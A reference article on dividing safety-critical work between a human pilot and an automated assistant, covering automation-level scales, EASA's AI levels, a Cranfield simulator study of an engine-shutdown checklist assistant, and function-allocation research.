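# Task Sharing Between a Human Operator and an AI Assistant in Safety-Critical Operations

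## Operators, assistants and who holds authority

In task sharing between a human operator and an AI assistant, software carries out part of a safety-critical job while a person stays in charge of the whole. The software may run a checklist, set a switch or steer for a while. The person watches it and can stop or reverse its actions at any time. Drivers, train crews, ships' officers and control-room staff work with some version of this arrangement. Aviation has the fullest record of it, partly because two pilots already divide the work of flying an airliner and partly because some proposed designs would give much of the second pilot's work to a machine.

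### Two pilots and an engine warning

An airliner's crew has two roles. The pilot flying controls the flight path, and the pilot monitoring runs the checklists and cross-checks the other pilot's actions. The roles have little to do with rank, so a captain may spend a whole flight as pilot monitoring and still have final authority.

Suppose a fire warning comes on for one engine shortly after takeoff. The pilot flying keeps the aircraft climbing, which is more urgent than the drill. The pilot monitoring names the warning, and both work through the drill once the aircraft is safely away from the ground. Several steps would do harm if the crew had picked the wrong engine. B777 Wiki's *FIRE ENG L, R*, an unofficial copy of the Boeing 777 drill, puts "Confirm" before four actions: turning off the autothrottle on the affected side, pulling that engine's thrust lever to idle, cutting its fuel, and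 pulling its fire switch. "Confirm" means that both pilots agree aloud before either acts. The next step, turning the fire switch to release the extinguishing agent, has no "Confirm", by which point the crew has settled which engine is affected.

Responding to an engine fire alert takes time. Airbus describes a case in which an A330 crew got a fire alert for engine 2 17 seconds after liftoff and kept climbing. At 2,400 feet, 51 seconds after the alert, the pilot flying pulled that engine's thrust lever to idle. The crew switched off the engine's master lever, which cuts the fuel, 2 minutes 27 seconds after the alert, and pressed the fire pushbutton 16 seconds later. These few lever and button movements took nearly two minutes, and someone had to fly the aircraft throughout.

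The agreement between the pilots matters because people sometimes pick the wrong engine. Business & Commercial Aviation (2017) describes an accident to an ATR 72, a twin-engined turboprop, in which a faulty solder joint caused the No. 2 propeller to feather, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow so that they gave no thrust. The autopilot made the right corrections, but the pilot flying disconnected it and pulled back the power lever of No. 1, the healthy engine. The pilot monitoring called out the correct lever and briefly questioned the move, but did not stop it in time, and 43 of the 58 people on board died. The airline's 22-line procedure for an engine failure at takeoff did not include a reminder to identify the failed engine.

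The second pilot is a safeguard, but one that can fail. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority ranks loss of control as the most important of its seven main safety issues and calls effective monitoring a key safety net against it.

### An assistant in the second seat

If software replaces the monitoring pilot, the mechanics of the drill may not change much. The software can detect the warning, bring up the right checklist, name the affected engine and, if it is connected to the fuel controls, cut the fuel. But the crew loses a second person who has her own view of the situation, can refuse, answers for what she does, and can land the aircraft alone if her colleague collapses. A designer has to replace each of these things or do without it, and needs some vocabulary to say which.

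The operator is the human in charge of the operation. Here that is the remaining pilot, and in other settings it could be a driver or a controller. An assistant is a system that carries out part of the operator's task and can select or perform actions itself, so a warning light does not count as one.

Authority is the power to decide on an action and carry it out. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) offers a usable test of authority, which is whether a team member has the "ability to make decisions without the need for approval from the other member". Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result, and it does not always rest with the member who has authority. A pilot who lets the assistant manage the speed gives up some authority over speed, but still has to explain if the aircraft flies too fast.

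An override is any act by which the operator stops, reverses or replaces what the assistant is doing. Examples include pressing a disconnect button, putting a switch back, and climbing away when the assistant has selected to land.

Whether an operator overrides at the right moment depends largely on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. NASA listed the signs that the crew of an Airbus A320 gets when an engine fails on the runway: a single chime, low readings on the engine display, the nose swinging off the centreline, and possibly a bang and some vibration. A pilot can perceive all of these and still misunderstand them, because the bang may sound like an engine surge or a burst tyre, and the vibration does not identify the cause either. Workload, the demand that current tasks place on a person's attention and capacity,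 is high in an engine fire just when the crew most needs to think.

Engineers also describe the operator's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. An operator in the loop takes part in each decision, an operator on the loop watches and can intervene, and an operator out of the loop does neither. Staying on the loop requires attention, so a pilot who has stopped looking at the display is out of the loop, even if the design and the manual place the pilot on it.

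### The Sheridan and Verplank scale

The best-known description of the stages between manual and automatic work comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. Sheridan explained in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that they were arguing against a popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The condensed scale below stays close to a plain version for air traffic controllers on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site.

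| Step | What the computer does | Where that leaves the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Does everything |
| 2–4 | Lists options, ranks them, or recommends one | Chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Must approve, or nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Must object, or the action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Learns of it afterwards |
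| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the human only on request (8) or when its own program provides for it (9) | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the human | Has no part |

In the engine drill, the difference between steps 5 and 6 determines what happens if the pilot doesn't respond. Suppose the pilot is talking to air traffic control and misses the assistant's message about cutting the fuel. The fuel stays on at step 5, which engineers call prior approval, but the assistant cuts it at step 6, where the pilot has only a veto window.

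Critics have complained that the scale gives designers no guidance on which step to choose. Sheridan replied that he and Verplank never intended it to. A more important limit here is that the scale describes how an action begins, but not whether the human can interrupt it once the computer has started. Two systems can both be at step 7 even if one has a good disconnect button and the other has none.

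### The European levels

EASA classifies AI systems largely by how much authority the human keeps over four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues set out in 2000 (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting). EASA calls the human the "end user", which here means the operator. Issue 02 has three levels, each in two parts, and EASA has since added a Level 0 below them.

| Level | What the AI-based system does | Authority of the end user | Example |
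|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the end user and no link to a decision | Does not arise | Background processing of sensor data |
| 1A | Supports the end user in taking in and analysing information | Full | Sorting or predicting information for a display |
| 1B | Supports the end user's decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
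| 2A | Acts automatically under the end user's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the end user steps in on an alert | Limited | One person overseeing a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no end user involved | None | – |

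Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out the action. If the assistant recommends shutting down engine 2 and the pilot moves the switch, that is Level 1B. If the pilot agrees and the assistant moves the switch, it is Level 2A, even though the pilot made the decision. EASA's example is an assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach.

In EASA's overview, the end user carries out all actions at Level 1, but a later note allows some automatic action at that level and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. The note probably refers to conventional equipment, because EASA also tells applicants to leave out of the classification any task that a system without machine learning performs. On that reading, an autopilot that follows a heading set by the pilot would not turn an AI route adviser into a Level 2 system.

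Levels 2 and 3 differ in who holds full authority. At Level 2 the end user gives up at most part of it, keeps full oversight and can override the system at any time. EASA calls the ability to intervene in every decision or action a strong prerequisite for both 2A and 2B. At Level 3 the system has full authority to decide and act. At 3A a person may still oversee the system, but can override only selected decisions, after an alert, when safety or security requires it. For example, the drone supervisor terminates a flight when it sets off an alarm, but does not follow each flight.

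Within Level 2, EASA separates cooperation (2A) from collaboration (2B). A cooperating system helps the operator achieve the operator's goal, following a division of tasks that the designer fixed in advance. A collaborating system works with the operator towards a shared goal, and the two can redivide the tasks as they go. EASA says that collaboration involves "shared situation awareness", but acknowledges that it uses the phrase for convenience, because the machine has only a representation of the situation.

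EASA assigns an assistant's level once, based on the most the system can do, so the level does not change during a flight. It tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level. For example, an assistant that only gives advice for the first nine hours of a flight but can cut the fuel in the tenth is Level 2 for the whole flight.

The rest of this reference is about Level 2. A modest example, which Inside Unmanned Systems picked out of Issue 02, is a taxiing system that detects obstacles with lidar (ranging by laser). The flight crew monitors it and can override or disconnect it at any time. The virtual co-pilot is a much more ambitious example, and it exposes an imbalance between authority and accountability. At Level 2B the pilot has only partial authority, yet EASA holds the end user as accountable for the operation as before. The pilot therefore answers for decisions made by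 someone or something else, which is hard to defend unless the pilot can really step in whenever a decision is wrong.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA published on 3 June 2026, leaves this core unchanged. EASA (2026) announced that it adds Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the draft's opening chapters, the human at Level 2 keeps control and can override at any moment, amid a "progressive release of partial authority". The phrase in Issue 02 was "partial release of authority". The new wording fits the move from 2A to 2B a little better and does not affect the override. The labels have changed more. In Issue 02, "human-AI teaming" was the name for all of Level 2, but in the summary of the draft it applies only to 2B. In a paper for a conference of aviation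 regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) called Level 2 "cooperation or collaboration", with automatic decisions or actions under human oversight. Both issues are non-binding guidance.

In much of the research on "human-AI teams", the AI advises and a human decides. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experiments from 53 papers. The AI had an advisory role in 32 of the experiments and a managing role in 2. The human's most common job was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. In one aviation simulation, two people handled an emergency and landed the aircraft while the AI suggested alternative airports, which is Level 1 in EASA's terms. The AI controlled some kind of movement in 17 studies, but that count includes video games such as Rocket League. Results about whether people take good advice are useful, but they provide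 little evidence about whether a pilot will catch a wrong action that is already under way.

### What an override depends on

A right to override is useful only if the operator notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, has time to act and is fit to act. EASA says that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and that regulators should ask whether the role expected of that human is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

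Problems are harder to notice for someone whose main job is to watch. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard requires that the user be in control and the automation subservient. The standard also warns that automation meant to lighten the work can instead cause distraction, boredom, complacency or a higher workload. An operator may therefore have full authority but be in a poor state to use it.

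An alert operator can still misunderstand the situation. The ATR 72 pilot had full authority over the autopilot, and when he overrode it, he replaced a correct response with a fatal one. His colleague had seen the mistake but could not undo it. An override therefore does not always improve safety, and a design should not be judged only by how easily the human can take over.

An assistant differs most from a human colleague in how fast it can act. On the A330, 96 seconds passed between the pilot pulling the thrust lever to idle and the crew cutting the fuel, and either pilot could have spoken up in that time. Software could do both within a second or two. Unless the designer built in a delay, the pilot would have only that long to notice if it had chosen the wrong engine.

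A two-pilot crew meets the fitness condition almost automatically, because if one pilot falls ill, the other flies. A single pilot working with an assistant is the only person who can override it. If that pilot becomes unconscious, an assistant that needs approval for each step will wait for approval the pilot cannot give, and one that acts unless vetoed will proceed as if the pilot had no objection.

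## A worked case: an assistant that runs an engine-shutdown checklist

In April 2026, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, a team from Cranfield University and the engine maker Rolls-Royce, published *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, a simulator study of an assistant that does the monitoring pilot's part of an engine drill. Each pilot was alone in a simulated Airbus A330 because, in the scenario, the second pilot was incapacitated. The left engine developed an oil-temperature problem, and software worked through the shutdown checklist. The study is small and reports no measurements of how well anyone flew. But the team had to specify who moves each control and after how many seconds, and the pilots could identify where the arrangement did not work.

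### How the assistant worked

The team began with a hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into goals and then into the actions needed to achieve them. They listed what each pilot and the aircraft do when the oil-temperature warning comes on, and noted whether the pilots confirm each step by sight, by voice or by the movement of a control. Then they replaced the monitoring pilot's actions with those the assistant would have to perform.

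SmartCockpit's *ECAM Philosophy*, an undated set of training slides for the A330 and A340, describes the two-pilot version. ECAM is the Airbus system that displays failures and their checklists. The pilot flying calls for "ECAM actions" and takes over the radio, and the other pilot works down the list. Before moving an engine master switch, which cuts the fuel, the other pilot puts a hand on it and asks for confirmation. The other pilot moves the switch only after the pilot flying has checked it and answered "confirm". The pilot flying keeps control of the thrust levers because moving one may change the flight path.

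Four pilots advised the Cranfield team on which tasks to give the assistant. They wanted it to keep to checklist actions and leave the larger decisions to the human, and they considered the engine master switch, which cuts the fuel, too significant for it to turn off alone. The human therefore kept that switch, the radio and the confirmations. This division seems to have applied when the pilot was in the seat. The team also had a "fully autonomous" version for when the pilot was out of the seat. The control software could move the master switch, so the assistant may have cut the fuel itself in those runs.

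In each run, a MATLAB script raised the oil temperature of the left engine in the flight simulation. When the simulated aircraft produced its warning, a second program sounded the alert and displayed the checklist. The script then went through the assistant's items in order. It paused for 5 to 10 seconds before each action so the pilot could cross-check it, then carried out the action and marked it as done. The pilot could stop the sequence at any point. The assistant did not learn or reason, although the paper's title includes the word "intelligent".

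For the routine items, the pilot had a set window in which to veto the assistant's action, which is step 6 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. When the pilot was out of the seat, nobody could veto, so in practice the assistant acted first and the pilot found out later, which is closer to step 7.

A pilot had up to three ways to follow what the assistant was doing. A screen showed finished items in green, unfinished ones in amber, and the item the assistant was about to perform in white, next to a countdown. A voice read out the actions and the time remaining. Motors moved the thrust lever whenever the assistant changed the thrust. White may have been an unlucky choice for the item that most needed the pilot's attention. Existing Airbus displays use white for remarks and blue for actions to carry out, and three of the four pilots had flown Airbus types.

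A pilot returning to the flight deck could also call up a log of the assistant's earlier actions, each with its time. The team discussed with the pilots whether reading the log should become standard procedure after a rest break, and whether it would give them enough information.

### Four pilots and their interviews

The pilots who had advised on the design also tested it. Two were military pilots, one was a commercial and test pilot, and one was a private pilot. All held the rank of captain, and they averaged 5,475 flying hours.

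Two of the four pilots flew six scenarios, trying the screen, the voice and the moving throttles separately, once in the seat and once out of it. The other two flew eight, which added a combined version in each position. Every scenario took place in cruise near London Heathrow. After each one, a human factors researcher interviewed the pilot for about 20 minutes, and the team sorted the comments into themes. Saunders and colleagues call the first pair a control group, but those pilots had the assistant too. The results contain no comparison with a pilot who did the checklist unaided, so they can't show whether the assistant helped.

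The checklist study's findings rest on what four people said afterwards, but the simulator could also have supplied measurements. *Simulation framework and development of the Future Systems Simulator* (Korek, Beecroft and colleagues, 2024) describes equipment that logs the pilot's inputs and the state of the aircraft 50 times a second, and that can take an eye tracker. In an earlier experiment in the simulator, twelve professional pilots flew instrument landings while the tracker recorded how often and for how long they looked at each screen. Similar data from the checklist study would have shown how long pilots looked at the countdown and whether the aircraft drifted from its altitude while they did.

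### Where the arrangement broke down

The main complaint was that watching the assistant became a separate task. One pilot said, "Now I can't be PF [pilot flying] because I'm reading the ECAM". The same pilot was also checking that the assistant wasn't about to move the wrong switch, and said it would be easy to miss that the descent was not armed while listening to a voice and watching a list.

In a two-pilot crew, the pilot flying has to look across only when the other pilot asks for a confirmation. The assistant never asked for one. Instead, each item had its own countdown, and because any item could be wrong, a careful pilot had to watch them all. The cues drew the pilots' attention, but Saunders and colleagues concluded that they also left the pilots monitoring the checklist and delayed the descent and the calls to air traffic control.

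The pilots would have secured the engine later anyway, after dealing with the loss of thrust and of an electrical generator, starting down, and talking to the controllers. A real flight in 2026 went much as they described. BALPA's *Uncommanded Engine Shutdowns from Fire Switch Release*, a note from the British pilots' union, reports that an A350 flying from Las Vegas to London lost thrust on one engine at night near Halifax, while the captain was resting. The pilot flying began a descent and made an urgency call while stabilising the aircraft. The crew tried to restart the engine only after the captain came back.

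The engine would not restart at first because its fire switch had popped out on its own. It relit only after the crew pushed the switch back in, on advice from maintenance staff. The first ECAM messages had not indicated an engine failure. In a similar case on an A320neo in 2024, the checklists then in use did not tell the crew to check the fire panel. An assistant that only ran the displayed checklist would probably have missed the cause too, and a pilot supervising the assistant would have had less attention left to find it.

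The Cranfield assistant also left out a step the pilots expected. Before shutting down one engine in cruise, they expected to set the other to maximum continuous thrust, the most it may deliver without a time limit. The assistant went ahead without this step, and the aircraft drifted down from its assigned altitude before anyone had coordinated a descent with air traffic control. In the A330 engine fire described earlier, Airbus recorded that the pilot flying pulled one lever to idle and pushed the other up to takeoff thrust in practically one movement, then brought the second lever back to maximum continuous a second later. In the simulator, the assistant had taken over the lever of the failing engine, and neither it nor the pilots advanced the other before the shutdown. A better script could add the step, but giving one lever to the assistant and the other to the pilot makes this kind of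 omission more likely.

The scenario added to the rush. It began at an altitude the aircraft could not hold on one engine, and the checklist started before the pilot could arrange a descent. One pilot called the altitude and the empty airspace unrealistic. The A350 crew also had to descend, so that need is realistic, but a fairer test would have let the pilot manage the descent before starting the checklist.

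The handover of the remaining items confused pilots. The assistant did its share and stopped, and the pilot had to notice that the rest were now theirs to do. "I'm picking up half a drill now because half a drill is done", one said. Another watched a countdown reach zero, wondered why nothing had moved, and then realised that the item was for the pilot. On some items the timer showed the time until the assistant acted, and on others it showed the time within which the pilot should act.

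The pilots had mixed views of the voice. One found it calming but expected that it and radio calls would drown each other out. Another liked it but wanted a way to silence it. A third thought it should announce only outcomes, such as the engine having shut down, rather than each checklist item. Saunders and colleagues nevertheless judged that the narration had improved the pilots' awareness of what the assistant was doing. The pilots may have disliked something that helped them, but this is hard to tell from interviews alone, because nobody tested what the pilots knew at the time.

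The override was the crudest part of the design because any intervention by the pilot switched the whole system off. To refuse a single step, a pilot had to do all the others alone, in the middle of the drill. "If I disagreed, I got no control", one pilot complained. Such disagreements are not necessarily mistakes. Another pilot pointed out that a captain may decide against the recommended checklist and keep the engine running, which with this assistant meant switching it off entirely.

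Pilots returned to their seats to find actions they could no longer veto. One disliked coming back to a procedure well under way that a pilot might not have started yet, and then having to work out what had happened. Another suggested training pilots to check the primary flight display for automatic actions as soon as they return.

### What the pilots and the researchers proposed

The pilots asked for much longer delays, although the original delays were based on their own estimates of how long the actions take. Those estimates reflected two people sharing a checklist, and were apparently a poor guide to how long one person needs to check the assistant's next action while flying. But one pilot noted that a long countdown gives the pilot more to watch, which takes attention away from nearly everything else.

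How much delay is tolerable also depends on the failure. The shutdown here was meant to spare the engine unnecessary damage, and one pilot said there was plenty of altitude and time. But Airbus warns that the engine's housing can contain a fire only for a limited time, so in a fire, an assistant that cut the fuel within seconds might justify some loss of comfort. The complaints about haste in the Cranfield study don't apply to fires.

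An activation button would remove the countdown. The pilot would fly, talk and diagnose first, then start the assistant when ready. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) provide some measured support for this idea in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*. They built a checklist along these lines at Delft University of Technology. The pilot pressed a button, the software moved the routine switches at half a second each, and the pilot could stop it. The pilot still operated every switch that normally needs a spoken confirmation. The display hid the automated steps and showed only those the pilot still had to do, which would have addressed the complaint about half a drill.

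Twelve airline pilots took part in the test, six using the automated list and six using a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist. With the automated list, median time spent on checklists was 31% lower for an electrical failure and 42% lower for a hydraulic one, and pilots decided where to land in about half the time. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups. These findings are tentative because the groups were small and the p-values for checklist time, 0.033 and 0.046, correspond to one-sided tests. Neither result would pass the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test.

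More importantly, the Delft pilots played the monitoring pilot and did not have to fly. They answered radio calls about as accurately with the automation as without it, but the experiment can't show whether a lone pilot could also have kept the aircraft under control. All the Delft pilots wanted more feedback on what the automation had done, and the Cranfield pilots agreed.

For critical switches, the Cranfield pilots wanted a replacement for a colleague's "confirm". Saunders and colleagues suggest splitting the movement so that the assistant makes one part and the pilot the other. The ATR 72 accident shows the weakness of spoken confirmation, which works only if both people wait for it. According to AINonline's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015), five seconds after the warning the captain who was flying announced that he was pulling back the No. 1 lever, although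 the captain beside him had told him to cross-check first. A two-part fuel switch would not have stopped that first pull on the lever, but it would prevent either the pilot or the assistant from completing a shutdown alone. For the same reason, it could not be used if the pilot's seat were empty.

The researchers drew three principles from the interviews. First, the assistant should use speech for important information, and the pilot should be able to turn it on and off. Second, the best mix of sight, sound and touch depends on the situation. The researchers lean towards visual and physical cues over narration, but acknowledge that the study did not identify the right combination. Third, designers should settle the assistant's authority and the operating procedures before they test it, and give it more authority when the pilot is away from the flight deck.

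They add that the assistant should adapt to the scenario, the pilot's input and the urgency of the failure. A fixed script could not test this. An adaptive assistant might wait for the pilot after an oil warning but act immediately on a fire. That would address several of the complaints, but the pilot would have to know whether the assistant was about to wait or act.

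## How tasks are divided between human and assistant

The Cranfield team divided the engine drill by listing its steps and asking four pilots which ones an assistant should do. Engineers call this kind of decision "function allocation". They have looked for a general way to make such decisions since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how people and machines should share the work of air navigation and traffic control.

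### Fitts's list

One chapter of the report compared people with the machines of the day in 11 statements. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them. In slightly plainer words, they are:

| Humans were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
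| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the human. In the engine drill, software would make the routine switch movements and the pilot would decide whether to keep the engine running. This division is close to what the Cranfield pilots asked for.

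Parts of the list are out of date. In 1951, no machine could reason inductively. De Winter and Dodou point out that by 2011 machine learning could do a version of this, and that computers could recognise faces better than people under some conditions. People outperform machines at even fewer of the listed tasks today. Fitts's report warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. This is a practical problem for aviation, because an airliner may stay in service for decades after its designers divide the work.

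Fitts wrote in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list". De Winter and Dodou still defend his list. They argue that it is simpler than any rival and captures the main regularity of automation, which is that machines get a job once they do it better. But they treat the list as a theory that explains allocations engineers have already made, which is a weaker claim than saying it will produce a good allocation for the next aircraft.

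### The work that automation creates

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to asking who does what. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that a task-by-task comparison of abilities misses the main effects of automation, which changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

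In the checklist study, for example, the pilot had to watch countdowns and resume a half-finished checklist. Neither task was on the monitoring pilot's original list, so no one could have assigned them by comparing human and machine abilities.

De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of teamwork are hard to prove wrong and don't give engineers a way to decide whether to automate a particular function. The reply is fair, since somebody has to decide whether the software may move the fuel switch. But it doesn't justify applying the rule literally, because whoever decides also has to consider the new work that automation creates, even where the machine is plainly better at the old work.

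Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described much of that new work, mainly in industrial process plants but with some examples from flight decks. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may have little to do with one another. They usually include two demanding jobs, watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

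Taking over is hard because something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator has to do it. She needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, when she is likely to be less skilled and busier. She also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out. An operator who has to act at once must do so without this knowledge.

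Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, even though gradual decline is often considered a virtue in people.

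The most serious irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that an organisation installs a computer because it can decide faster and use more information than a person, then asks a person to confirm that its decisions are correct. The person can't follow the calculation in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Fitts's report had warned of some of this. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and it called for active human roles. People who treated the list as a rule mostly left out these warnings.

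### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced a single level of automation for the whole system with a separate level for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. EASA later borrowed these four functions.

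With the pilot in the seat, the division of work between the pilot and the Cranfield assistant varied by stage, so a single number for the whole system would leave out most of the detail. Information gathering and analysis were automatic. Sensors supplied the oil temperature, and the warning identified the engine and brought up its checklist. At the deciding stage, a script set the order of the items and the pilot could veto them. At the acting stage, the assistant moved the thrust lever and the pilot moved the engine master switch.

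The model also distinguishes between designs that look equally automated. One assistant might diagnose every fault but take no action. Another might diagnose nothing but carry out a list of actions when the pilot presses a button, roughly as the Delft checklist did for its routine switches. An error by the first assistant gives the pilot a bad diagnosis but leaves the aircraft unchanged, while an error by the second means a switch is already in the wrong position.

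Researchers still disagree about how useful such levels are. Critics cited in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) object that the levels fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley defend the levels, answering that they can change during an operation and that they give a definite meaning to vague terms such as "semi-autonomous". The critics' point about interchangeability is a little unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Still, their four stages describe what the machine does and leave out what the human must do to keep up with it.

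### Interdependence analysis

Matt Johnson and colleagues developed a method for analyzing how the parties to a job depend on each other. The analyst breaks the job into subtasks and asks, for each one, who could do it, who could support whoever does it, and what the two need from each other. Each party needs to be able to observe the other's relevant state and actions, predict what the other will do next, and direct the other when something should change.

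Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, asked for observability and directability in automated systems, and counted seeing what the machine will do next as part of observability. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from an aviation project, groups observability, predictability and directability together.

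Suppose fog closes the destination airport an hour before landing. A lone pilot has an assistant that can propose a diversion and load a route but can't choose the airport.

| Subtask | Pilot | Assistant | What each needs from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the destination is closed | Can do it, but may be busy | Can do it from weather and airport messages | The pilot sees how old the messages are; the assistant receives anything the controller said by voice |
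| Rank the alternatives | Can do it slowly, and knows about the ill passenger | Can do it quickly for fuel, weather and runway length | The pilot sees the reasons and can add or remove an airport |
| Choose one | Does it | Supports, by warning if fuel is short | The pilot can foresee the fuel left at landing; the assistant registers the choice |
| Get clearance from air traffic control | Does it | Supports, by drafting the request | The assistant knows whether the clearance has arrived |
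| Load and start the new route | Checks and activates it | Loads it | The pilot knows when the aircraft will turn and can cancel |

Fitts's rule would only assign the ranking to the assistant and the choice to the pilot. The last column also lists things that somebody has to build. For example, the aircraft should not turn before the controller clears it, but the pilot receives the clearance by voice. Either the assistant has to understand the radio call or the pilot has to enter the clearance, which is one more task for the pilot.

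The table also shows where one party can cover for the other. If the assistant loses its weather data, the pilot can still rank the airports, as long as the charts and fuel figures are within reach and the pilot remembers how. However, nobody can choose an airport if the pilot stops responding.

Such a table gets long quickly and doesn't show timing. In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) describe a pilot who controls the aircraft's pitch by hand while an autothrottle controls its speed. Each job looks separate on paper, but when the autothrottle changes the speed, the pitch changes too and the pilot has to correct it. They argue that designers may find such effects only in a detailed simulation or in real operations.

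### Tests for an allocation

Feigh and Pritchett set out requirements that any allocation should meet, rather than looking for the best possible one. These include that each party should be able to do each of its tasks, handle all of them together under realistic conditions, and manage the coordination that the division creates. Combined with Bainbridge's arguments, these requirements lead to five tests a designer can apply to a proposed action.

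An assistant can reasonably have more freedom over actions that the operator can easily undo. A pilot can delete a route that the assistant has loaded, but can't recover fuel burned on the way to the wrong airport or extinguishing agent released into an engine. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) used a related criterion, recommending high levels of automated decision-making for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk. The two criteria differ because a reversible action can still be dangerous. A pilot can push a thrust lever forward again after it has been moved to idle, but idling the wrong one just after takeoff could still kill everyone on board.

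Who should handle a failure can depend on how quickly it develops. Bainbridge would leave a shutdown to the operator if the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, an operator may gain time with responses practised until they need little thought, as pilots do with some emergency drills.

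The designer also has to consider whether the operator can check the action, and how much time and effort checking takes. Bainbridge reports an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. If a human is supposed to check each decision, the computer may have to use a method and speed that the human can follow, even if a less transparent method would be better. In the diversion, the pilot can easily check a ranking by remaining fuel and runway length. If the ranking combined forty weighted factors, the pilot would probably either accept it on trust or redo it.

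The fourth test is whether each party's tasks form a coherent job. Feigh and Pritchett recommend giving each party tasks that draw on the same information and serve a goal it can recognise. The opposite approach is to automate everything possible and leave the human the rest. The Cranfield design fails this test because it split the two thrust levers between the assistant and the pilot. The test also covers workload over time, since a division that keeps the pilot's average workload comfortable can still overload the pilot for a few minutes, as when a controller changes the route and the pilot has to reprogram the flight computer, answer the radio and find new charts at the same time.

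As far as possible, whoever has authority over an action should also be accountable for it. Feigh and Pritchett use Woods's term "responsibility-authority double-bind" for cases where automation carries out a task but a human remains responsible for the outcome. If the human can't oversee the automation knowledgeably, she has to rely on it, and others may later count her misplaced trust as human error. EASA's Level 2B carries this risk. A designer could list every action the assistant can start, name who is accountable for each, and ask whether that person could have foreseen and stopped it. If not, either the authority or the accountability should be reassigned.

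These tests conflict in the cases that matter most. Cutting fuel to a burning engine is urgent, but it is also hard to undo at low altitude and dangerous if the assistant has chosen the wrong engine. No scoring system resolves this conflict. If there is time for a human check, the risk of error is a strong reason to require one. If there isn't, the case for automatic action depends entirely on how reliably the assistant identifies the engine, and the designer should say so instead of counting an override the operator has no time to use as a safeguard.

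### How much to automate

Many researchers expect more automation to improve performance while everything works, but to worsen it when the automation fails and a person who has become less involved in the task has to take over. Onnasch and colleagues called this trade-off the lumberjack effect in a 2014 meta-analysis, because taller trees fall farther. The National Academies treat it as one of the main findings in the field.

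The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and around 0 if it has no consistent trend.

| Measure | Pooled tau | One-tailed p-value |
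|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while automation worked | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance on the main task after automation broke down | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |

Reported workload also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.24), but this result was not statistically significant.

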